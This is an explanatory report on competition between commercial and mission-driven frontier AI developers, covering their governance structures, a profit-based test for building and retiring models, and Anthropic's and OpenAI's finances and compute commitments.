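# Competition between for-profit and mission-driven developers of frontier AI

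## What for-profit and mission-driven developers are and how they are funded

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best-known Western ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and China has several more, including DeepSeek. Developers spend very large sums on research, computing and salaries before a model earns anything, so they need early funding from shareholders, a parent company, donors or a government. Some developers are ordinary businesses, while others say publicly that a mission comes first, such as making AI safe or spreading its benefits widely. Both kinds sell similar products to the same customers and compete for the same researchers and chips.

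Nearly every developer professes some social aim. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares the public commitments of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with their incentive, as private companies, to beat competitors and gain market share. Since the commitments sound similar, a useful definition of for-profit and mission-driven developers has to be based on what each type maximises.

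### What each kind maximises

A for-profit, or commercial, developer invests only when it expects the investment to pay its owners. Let Π stand for the total profit the developer expects from a plan after all its costs. Of the plans open to it, a commercial developer takes the one with the highest Π, and if every Π is below zero it takes none. A mission-driven developer will give up some profit for a stated social aim, whatever its legal form. It takes the plan with the highest value of

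Π + λS

where S measures how much the plan does for the aim, and λ (lambda) is the profit the developer would give up for one more unit of S. A commercial developer is the special case in which λ is zero.

For example, suppose a developer can earn $10 billion by releasing a model now, or $8 billion by first testing it for three more months, which would add five units of safety. The commercial developer releases now, while the mission-driven one waits if λ is above $0.4 billion a unit. If waiting would instead earn $11 billion, because corporate customers pay more for a reliable model, both developers wait, and observers can't infer λ or a mission from the delay.

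A developer with λ well above zero can also look commercial for years. If its leaders believe that AI will be safer with them at the frontier, revenue, speed and market share all count towards S. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise, and that it will not slow the frontier on its own. This position may be sincere, but a commercial developer would take it too, so an assessor should give it little weight until the company gives something up for it.

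A company can donate its profit without forgoing any of it. In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg distinguish "socially oriented" for-profits, which pursue their mission through the business itself, from "income-generating" ones, which run a competitive business and pass the surplus to a charitable owner, as Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk do. To a rival, an income-generating company is like any other competitor because it seeks the highest Π, whoever receives the money. By the definition above, it is a commercial developer, even though its owner is charitable.

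### The legal forms

A nonprofit has no owners and cannot pay out its surplus. Its directors have a legal duty to serve its charitable purpose, which a state attorney general can enforce in the United States. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, trains models and publishes their weights, the trained parameters that let others run the models themselves. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million for that work. Anthropic has raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count, about 900 times as much.

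A capped-profit company limits its investors' returns and passes anything above the cap to a nonprofit parent. OpenAI adopted this structure in 2019, capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and abandoned it in 2025. No major developer uses it today.

A public benefit corporation has shareholders like any other US company, but its charter also names a public benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting good. This legal structure protects directors who favour the mission but does little to make them favour it, because Delaware lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance these interests, and courts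 generally defer to the board. Anthropic similarly says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the structure permits balancing without making directors directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders. A company can also give up its public benefit status. Elon Musk's xAI started as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023 but had dropped the status by May 2024, CNBC later reported.

Anthropic and OpenAI each give a separate body power over the company's board. OpenAI's is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company and appoints its directors. Anthropic's is a trust, which holds a special class of shares created for it (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Those shares let the trust elect most of the board but give it no claim on profits. Unlike the Foundation, the trust therefore does not gain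 financially when its company does well.

A corporate laboratory sits inside a larger firm. Google DeepMind has no outside investors. Alphabet, Google's parent, pays for the research and decides what to do with the results. Such a parent can wait a long time for a return. In 2019, Google waived about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. This may only have been a long-term investment, though an outsider could have mistaken it for commitment to a mission.

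Some laboratories depend on subsidies from a state or a private backer. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which trains the Falcon models. DeepSeek started in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund whose co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs DeepSeek.

λ cannot be inferred from any of these forms alone. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations with a mission body above them, yet Eldar and Ørberg class Anthropic as socially oriented and OpenAI, since 2025, as mainly income-generating. A subsidised laboratory might serve the public, or its backer's pride or foreign policy. A developer's form determines what its directors are free to do, but inferring λ also requires evidence of how the developer behaves.

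### How the contest arose

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence, which it defines as autonomous systems that can do most paid work better than people. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI later said it received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

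In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to help it scale research and deployment, according to its *Our structure*. The announcement at the time cited billions of dollars for cloud computing and for attracting talented people. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. A competitive model had come to cost more than donors would give, and the profit cap was OpenAI's attempt to take investors' money without working only for them. The nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary, and its directors had an enforceable duty to put the charitable mission first, as the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain stressed when OpenAI later moved to change the arrangement.

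Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five others in 2021. According to Martin Cid Magazine, the new company defined itself by its willingness to move more slowly than its rivals. It never tried to fund itself through donations, and it raised $124 million from private investors in its first months. From then on, the market had two developers with similar stated aims that both sold to customers and needed new capital for each new model.

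The first hard test of mission control came at OpenAI, where the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors responsible for the dismissal were leaving. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust and not a dispute over safety. The episode is still the best evidence available on how effective a legal power of removal is when staff and funders oppose its use.

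OpenAI then sought to restructure. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that a group of nonprofits led by the San Francisco Foundation objected that OpenAI "has failed to protect its charitable assets". Earlier proposals would have left OpenAI's nonprofit mostly handing out grants. On 28 October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed a version that kept the nonprofit in control on paper. The operating business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with ordinary shares and no profit cap. At closing, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The OpenAI Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

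Anthropic sought the same kind of capital in a different way. It became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026 and kept its trust in place.

### A procedure for classifying a developer

An assessor can ask four questions about any developer.

1. What has it done at a financial loss? Find a decision in which a more profitable course was open and the developer turned it down. Then ask whether later sales, easier hiring or a friendlier regulator would explain the choice anyway.
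2. Who can remove its directors? Ask also whether those people gain when profits rise, and whether they have ever used the power.
3. Who must approve a change of purpose? If management can rewrite the purpose alone, it binds nobody.
4. What does it owe its funders? A donor can claim nothing back. Shareholders expect growth but cannot demand repayment, while lenders and suppliers with signed contracts can sue.

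The first question deserves the most weight because it is the only one that concerns the current value of λ. The others help to judge whether λ would hold through a bad year or a change of chief executive.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic provides one clear example under the first question. It sought assurances that the US military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, The Next Web reported in "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (October 2026). Eldar and Ørberg point out that a developer that declines such work risks both revenue and position in a market where government demand is increasingly important. The size of Anthropic's loss is unknown, and its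 stand may have won it some customers and recruits. Still, a developer with λ at zero would have had good reason to accept the government's terms.

Anthropic's philanthropy is weaker evidence, because a company can give profit away and still choose its products by profit alone. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and that the company has put about 5% of itself into a Public Benefit Fund.

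The trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders elect the other three through a single jointly held share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. When the trust picks one of its four, the "designated" director, or removes them without cause, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the matter to a vote of employees, according to a TechCrunch story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October 2026. The trust therefore has sole control over three seats, the same number as the founders, and employees may decide the seventh. This fits Mowshowitz's reading that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

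The trust had also left one of its board seats empty since May, so in October it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees choose their own successors. Nobody outside has yet seen the trust remove a director against the founders' wishes.

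The third question is harder to answer for Anthropic. Delaware's default rule is that a change to the charter needs a board resolution and a majority of votes. Under that rule, either the founders or a board majority picked by the trust could block any change of purpose. Eldar and Ørberg mention a failsafe that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the trust and its powers. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such override in the company's charter before the share sale and inferred that it sits in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published as of early October. The charter's wording has already changed once, though the change looks harmless. The programmer Simon Willison compared the filings and found that the 2021 purpose was the "cultural, social and technological improvement" of humanity, while later versions have "long term benefit"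 instead (Willison, 2026).

For now, Wall Street cannot override Anthropic's safety mission by vote, although Martin Cid Magazine describes the worry that it can. Public shareholders together never hold more than 49.9% of the vote, and big partners such as Amazon and Google hold shares with no ordinary vote. The founders' voting share lapses only once fewer than three of them have remained in its holding company for 90 days. Anthropic's contracts put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash, and a company with that much to pay cannot give up profit for long.

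Anthropic can provisionally be classed as mission-driven because it made one costly refusal and has a structure that outside investors cannot vote to remove. The size of λ remains uncertain and depends a good deal on seven people.

#### OpenAI

For OpenAI, the answer depends on the type of decision. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that, under terms Delaware's attorney general secured, OpenAI's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Delays cost money, so these count under the first question,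 though nobody has published which models the committee held up, for how long or why.

On all other matters, the incentives are commercial. Eldar and Ørberg argue that OpenAI can now present a Pentagon contract as income for its charity, which Anthropic's structure does not allow. The charity has spent little so far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the charity held that amount at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants during the year. But the restructuring was only two months old by then, and the Foundation has yet to fulfil a $25 billion commitment to health programmes, disease research and AI resilience.

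The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group. Transformer reported that the Foundation alone can remove them, whereas Not For Private Gain described its right to fire them as non-exclusive. The more practical difficulty is that most of the Foundation's directors would have to discipline themselves. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign page. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

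The Foundation's board would have to approve a change of purpose, under the scrutiny of two attorneys general. The same campaigners note that OpenAI nonetheless dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this promise still stands and to say whether the Foundation would keep its powers after a sale of shares to the public, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

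An assessor should therefore treat OpenAI as commercial in what it builds and sells, but with a mission that has constrained its release decisions to some degree. The assessor cannot use the procedure to determine how broadly that constraint applies, because OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.

#### Google DeepMind

DeepMind is classified as a commercial developer, based on its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its votes and can replace its directors. DeepMind has no separate charter that outsiders could enforce. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had turned them down. DeepMind has given away valuable work, notably the protein structures its AlphaFold system predicted, but this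 cost Alphabet little and earned it a great deal of goodwill. The remaining doubt concerns individual managers, who may hold back a product for reasons of conscience without anyone outside hearing of it.

#### DeepSeek

The procedure works least well for DeepSeek. The company publishes its models' weights, which lets anyone run them without paying it. This could be a sacrifice, but open weights also win users abroad, attract engineers and undercut richer rivals, so a commercial challenger might do the same. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek priced its models slightly above cost and that open release was more a matter of culture than of commerce. His control of the company answers the second and third questions and leaves no independent body to check. On the fourth, the money comes from his own hedge fund, which could ask for nothing back or for everything, and outsiders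 would not know which. Only the accounts could show whether Liang has knowingly covered losses on open models year after year, which would put λ above zero, or whether the models pay for themselves, in which case DeepSeek may simply be an efficient business.

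## The test for entering, investing again and shutting down

Whether a commercial developer builds an AI model depends on Π, its expected total profit. Calculating Π requires the investment cost K, the profit flow π, the replacement rate δ and a discount rate r, the yearly return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. The calculation is simplest when the developer has no mission-driven rival, because π then depends only on customers and other businesses.

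### Entry

A model usually earns most when it is new. If its profit flow starts at π dollars a year and shrinks at the rate δ, the flow after t years is π·e^(−δt). A dollar that arrives after t years is worth only e^(−rt) dollars at launch, since investors could have been earning r in the meantime. Adding up the discounted profit over all the years after launch gives π/(r + δ), so

Π = π/(r + δ) − K

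and entry pays if π/(r + δ) is at least K. Here K includes failed experiments, because no developer can pay only for the ones that work. Money spent a year before launch also counts for more than its face value, by a year's return at r.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, states the same condition in terms of usage. A supplier trains a model if its margin on each unit of usage, multiplied by the discounted usage it expects over the model's life, covers the one-time training cost. The condition follows Paul Romer's 1990 work on how the owner of a design recovers the cost of creating it. It holds for any pattern of sales. When sales shrink at a steady rate, the margin multiplied by discounted usage equals π/(r + δ).

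Suppose K is $8 billion, r is 10%, δ is 50% a year and π is $6 billion. The model is worth 6/(0.1 + 0.5) = $10 billion at launch, $2 billion more than it cost, so entry is profitable. The break-even profit flow is 8 × 0.6 = $4.8 billion.

That $2 billion gain is easy to lose. A one-in-five chance that training produces nothing saleable would reduce the expected value to $8 billion and eliminate the gain. The investment returns 25% a year, the value of r at which π/(r + δ) equals K, so entering is also not worthwhile if investors require more. The discounted profit takes about two years and eight months to repay K, a long time to rely on a forecast in this market.

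### Shorter lives and larger costs

With a δ of 50%, the model still earns 61% of its original profit flow after one year and half of it after about 17 months. The table shows the effect of doubling δ or K while r stays at 10% and π at $6 billion.

| Case | Value at launch | Gain or loss after K | Break-even π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: K = $8bn, δ = 50% | $10.0bn | +$2.0bn | $4.8bn |
| Shorter life: δ = 100% | $5.5bn | −$2.5bn | $8.8bn |
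| Doubled cost: K = $16bn | $10.0bn | −$6.0bn | $9.6bn |
| Both | $5.5bn | −$10.5bn | $17.6bn |

With K at $8 billion, entry is unprofitable once δ exceeds 65%. Doubling the discount rate to 20% has a much smaller effect, raising the break-even profit flow only to $5.6 billion. Estimating how long the model will sell is therefore usually more useful to analysts than refining the discount rate.

The best measurements of model life are in Zhang, Zhang and Xu's *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which uses weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Measured from four weeks after it first appeared, the median frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks and about 96% within a year. A falling share overstates δ while the market is growing, because a smaller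 share of a bigger market can bring in as much revenue. If the market grows as fast as the leading developers' total revenue has, by the paper's estimates, a dollar of yearly revenue soon after launch is worth roughly 53 to 65 cents over the version's whole life. In the base example, a dollar of yearly profit is worth $1.67. On the marketplace's figures, and with a constant profit margin, an $8 billion version would need an initial profit of about $12 billion to $15 billion a year.

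A δ of 50% is therefore too low for a single version sold to customers like these. It is closer to the rate at which a developer's lead over its rivals closes after a strong release, which Zhang and colleagues found to be 50% to 70% a year. The base example fits best if "the model" means a whole generation that the developer keeps current with updates, and π is what remains after paying for those updates.

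The right δ also depends on who is buying and what for. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of text. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly, but they don't appear in the data. On OpenRouter, a frontier version's share halved in nine weeks for programming and in about seven months for role-play, but did not decline over the first year for translation.

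### Renewal

The same test applies to paying for another generation. If the next model costs $16 billion, the developer needs to expect a profit flow of at least $9.6 billion from it. With an expected flow of $10 billion, the model would be worth $16.7 billion, so investing again is worthwhile. With $8 billion, it would be worth only $13.3 billion, and a commercial developer should stop, even if its current model has been a great success.

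In this test, π is the extra profit from having the new model, so it excludes sales that the new model takes from the old one. In the base example, a two-year-old model still earns $2.2 billion a year and has $3.7 billion of value left. If a successor took all its customers at once, renewal would be worth $3.7 billion less than the simple calculation gives. In practice the correction tends to be smaller because most of those customers would have left anyway. Zhang and colleagues estimate that other companies' newer versions take about four fifths of the share that a frontier version loses, while the developer's own successors take between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely a developer's versions substitute for one another.

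K is also lower for a developer that is renewing than for a newcomer, because data, training methods, infrastructure and partly trained models carry over from one generation to the next. Entering at a loss can therefore make sense. With δ at 100%, the first model in the example loses $2.5 billion, but entry still pays if it saves the developer more than that, in present value, on later models that pass the test themselves. This argument is legitimate, but it can be used to justify almost any loss. An assessor should ask which later model will benefit and by how much, and should reject a chain of models in which each depends on the next to justify it.

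### Shutdown

Once the model is on sale, the $8 billion is a sunk cost and has no bearing on whether to keep serving it. The developer should continue as long as revenue covers the costs it would save by stopping, such as rented chips, electricity and support staff. Rent on chips under a contract it can't cancel counts only up to the amount it could earn by subletting them. If a newer model could use the same chips more profitably, the profit the developer gives up is a cost of keeping the old one.

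If demand is lower than expected and π is $2 billion, the model is worth $3.3 billion. The developer has lost $4.7 billion on its investment, but shutting the model down would lose the remaining $3.3 billion too. For any π between zero and $4.8 billion, the developer will keep serving its existing model but won't pay for another like it.

The marketplace data fit this pattern. Developers typically kept a version available for eight months after its share fell below 10% of its peak, and its share was about 1% of the peak when they switched it off.

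### Why a company can lose money on profitable models

Accounts that charge research and training to the year the developer pays for them can show a loss every year even if every model is a good investment. Suppose the developer in the base example launches one model a year, each costing twice as much as the last and starting with twice the profit flow. Every model is worth 25% more than it cost.

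| Year | Cost of the new model | Profit flow from all models on sale | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8bn | $4.7bn | −$3.3bn |
| 2 | $16bn | $12.3bn | −$3.7bn |
| 3 | $32bn | $26.4bn | −$5.6bn |
| 4 | $64bn | $53.8bn | −$10.2bn |
| 5, if K stays at $64bn | $64bn | $70.4bn | +$6.4bn |
| 5, if there is no new model | none | $32.6bn | +$32.6bn |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of the industry on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, "Each model makes money, but the company loses money." In his deliberately simplified example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. That same year, the company spends $10 billion on the next model, so it loses $7 billion.

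Young companies often have growing losses. In *How to think about AI company finances*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives the example of a coffee chain that reports record losses because it keeps opening shops, each of which will pay for itself in time. Lee distinguishes such a company from a doomed one by its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells. Amazon was still losing money in 2001, but its gross margin was 21%. MoviePass, which sold cinema subscriptions for less than it paid for the tickets, had a gross margin of −159% in the first half of 2018.

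An AI developer also needs a positive gross margin, but that margin is less reassuring than a coffee chain's. The chain can stop opening shops and live off the ones it has, whereas a developer that stops training soon has an outdated product. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested to Amodei that a developer without a next model would make a profit for about two months before its margins disappeared. Two months is probably too pessimistic for the market as a whole, but model versions lose share on OpenRouter at close to that pace. A developer therefore spends on its next model partly to keep the revenue it already has.

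A developer's accounts can therefore look best just after it stops paying for new models. In the last row of the table, stopping turns a loss of $10.2 billion into a profit of $32.6 billion. Without new models, that profit falls to about $20 billion the next year and $12 billion the year after. Customers notice little at first, since the old models are still worth serving.

The first sign of failure is therefore more likely to be a missing next model than a shutdown, so an assessor should look for cancelled training runs, unused options on computing capacity and researchers who leave without being replaced. A few months without a release are weak evidence of failure on their own, because each release has a fixed cost for evaluation, safety work and setting up the service. Zhang and colleagues show in a theoretical model that a developer does better to let improvements build up until a release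 is worth that cost.

Amodei replied to Patel that K cannot grow much faster than the economy forever, and that profits will appear once K levels off. The fifth year in the table shows how this could happen. He also expects three or four companies to share the market, as in cloud computing, with modest but positive margins, which depends on what keeps other companies out.

### What makes profit last

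If anyone could enter on the same terms, developers would keep entering until π fell to $4.8 billion, where a new model just repays its cost. To earn more than that for long, a developer needs something competitors cannot copy or buy.

In 1986 the economist David Teece identified two such protections. Appropriability is the degree to which an innovator can keep others from using its knowledge, through patents or secrecy. Complementary assets are the other things needed to turn that knowledge into something customers will pay for, such as factories, distribution or a trusted brand. In 2024 Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied this framework to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models*.

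Developers found patents to be of little use. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and much AI research is too abstract to patent. Secrecy works better, because developers can withhold a model's weights, its training data and the details of how they tuned it, and people learn some of the skills involved mainly by working alongside those who have them. But employees change jobs and files leak. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began taking requests for access from researchers. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

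The leak did not stop customers from adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and this is one reason why Azoulay and colleagues put more weight on complementary assets. They list six:

- computing power for training
- the infrastructure to serve a model reliably
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for measuring performance
- large stocks of training data that are not public
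- feedback from users, which can improve a model and so attract more users

Serving includes distribution. A company that owns a web browser or a messaging app can make its own model the default and use the information it already has about the user. Such advantages can last a long time. For example, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the insulin market more than two decades after the patents on their formulations expired.

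Cheaper computing raises π by cutting the serving cost, and it also lowers K. Good distribution mainly lowers δ, because customers who would have to change their habits or rebuild their software are slower to leave. If it lowered δ from 50% to 30% in the base example, the same model would be worth $15 billion instead of $10 billion.

A developer that rents an essential asset, such as a distribution channel with no good substitute, may lose its profit to the asset's owner. Before the developer has spent K, the owner can charge at most $2 billion for access, since the developer would not enter at any higher price. Afterwards, the owner could demand almost the full $10 billion, because the developer would still rather serve the model than shut it down. The developer should therefore agree on terms before it starts to spend.

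Azoulay and colleagues predict that a few companies will dominate frontier models and that most newcomers will be confined to building applications on top of them. They are less sure which companies will dominate, since cheaper training methods could reduce the value of today's computing clusters, and the assets that matter most may not exist yet. The rapid loss of share on OpenRouter shows that individual versions are short-lived, but not that developers lack a lasting advantage. When a developer's own release put it ahead, Zhang and colleagues found no detectable decline in its extra revenue within a year, because its later versions kept the customers. OpenRouter also leaves out the consumer apps and long corporate contracts where distribution should matter most.

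### Common errors

Using revenue instead of profit flow makes almost any model look worth building. If the $6 billion in the base example is what remains of $10 billion in revenue, an analyst who uses the revenue will value the model at $16.7 billion instead of $10 billion. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5's launch, then took in about $6 billion during the model's four months as its main model, of which only about $2 billion was left after computing costs. A company's net loss can mislead in the opposite direction. Anthropic's prospectus shows a loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz explains came from revaluing notes it had issued to investors, but its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive.

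Sunk costs distort decisions about unfinished models as well as finished ones. Suppose a developer has spent $6 billion of the $8 billion when it learns that π will be only $2 billion. The finished model would be worth $3.3 billion and needs $2 billion more, so the developer should complete it, even though the project was not worth starting at a cost of $8 billion. It should stop only if π were below $1.2 billion. For the same reason, heavy past losses are not a reason to forgo the next model, although they may be evidence that the developer's forecasts are too optimistic.

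Analysts often overestimate a model's life by using how long it stays on sale. Zhang and colleagues found a median service life of 16 months, but developers typically announced a version's retirement after 11, by which time it had earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on the marketplace. Using the life of servers overestimates it even more. Large technology companies write servers off over five or six years, which corresponds to a δ of roughly 30% and would value the base example at $15 billion.

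Finally, the test assumes that a developer can always raise K for a model that passes, which is often false. The company in the table of yearly results loses $22.9 billion in its first four years. If investors will provide only $20 billion, it runs out of money in the fourth year, even though every model it built was worth more than it cost. One guess, from the forum post *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, is that OpenAI and Anthropic could each raise perhaps $250 billion to $500 billion more from investors while unprofitable, but probably not $1 trillion.

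The danger is greater because developers have to reserve computing capacity a year or two before they need it. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a company that bought $1 trillion of computing for a year and then had revenue of $800 billion would go bankrupt. A company could also go bankrupt if demand grew as it predicted, but a year later. An assessor should therefore check separately whether the developer's cash and firm funding would cover its commitments if revenue arrived a year late.

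## What frontier models cost and earn

No developer publishes K or π for a single model, and company accounts mix revenue from current models with spending on future ones. An analyst has to separate the two before using the entry test. Anthropic's prospectus is the best source for trying to do this.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Very little of that loss came from building or selling AI. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares gain value, the borrower records a loss. If notes sold for $10 billion convert into shares now worth $30 billion, the loss is $20 billion, though no cash leaves the company. *Anthropic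 files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports another $8.7 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments. The operating loss, which counts only revenue and the costs of running the business, was $693 million.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6bn | $16.3bn | $17.0bn |
| Operating expenses | $12.7bn | $17.0bn | $17.5bn |
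| of which computing | $7.3bn | $8.95bn | nearly $10bn |
| Operating loss | $8.1bn | $0.7bn | $0.6bn |
| Net loss | about $42bn | $80.7bn | $23.3bn |

The 2025 figures come from a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). About $34 billion of that year's net loss was an accounting charge. A US prospectus must contain audited annual accounts, but the 2026 figures are unaudited, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

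Anthropic also reports an "adjusted" operating profit of $1.6 billion for the first half, excluding share-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts. It is reasonable to exclude the gifts when judging the business, but not the share-based pay, because researchers who didn't get shares would want more cash.

The cash figures look better than the operating loss. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's free cash flow for the first half at about $3.45 billion, which is the $3.93 billion its operations brought in minus the $482 million it spent on equipment and other capital items. Part of this came from the timing of customer payments and supplier bills, so some of it could reverse.

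Results also vary so much that one quarter is a poor guide to the next. Anthropic earned about 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, then $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and roughly $1.70 in the third. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

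### Computing that Anthropic must pay for

The draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of computing commitments over about ten years. Anthropic must pay about 80% of that, or roughly $414 billion, no matter how little computing it uses.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | If Anthropic uses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | $161.2bn | not reported | pays in full, except after a default |
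| Google | at least $111.1bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | pays Google the difference |
| Amazon | $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | similar terms to Google's |
| xAI | up to $84.5bn | to 2029 | can cancel most of it at 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | pays in full, unless Microsoft breaches the contract |
| AMD | over $20bn | not reported | not reported |

The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts add up to $413.7 billion, so they appear to be the fixed 80%.

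Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October prospectus, and Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion. The final version in November put all computing and infrastructure commitments at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). If 70% to 80% of this larger sum is also fixed, Anthropic would owe $630 billion to $720 billion regardless of demand. Its customers have committed to far less. Usage-based sales made up 80% of first-half revenue, and many large customers have no long-term contract.

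A year without revenue growth would do Anthropic little harm. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would owe $71 billion for infrastructure and perhaps $22 billion for everything else, leaving it $25 billion short. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It then raised another $79 billion before fees by selling 956 million new shares at $83, according to its announcement (2026). Several flat years would be more dangerous because new contracts keep starting. A single equipment lease costs about $25 billion a year for five years, and Anthropic warns that missing some payments could put it in default on other agreements.

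These contracts also affect Anthropic's decision whether to keep training new models. In a downturn, it might earn very little by subletting its chips, so it would have reason to continue training after a developer with cancellable contracts had stopped. A fall in demand therefore might not drive Anthropic out as soon as rivals hope.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its numbers come from sources that vary widely in quality. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, gives figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) collects company announcements and newspaper reports. The computing budget comes from *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the costs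 and progress of AI.

| OpenAI figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.07bn | audited, leaked |
| Total costs, 2025 | $34bn | audited, leaked |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $20.9bn | audited, leaked |
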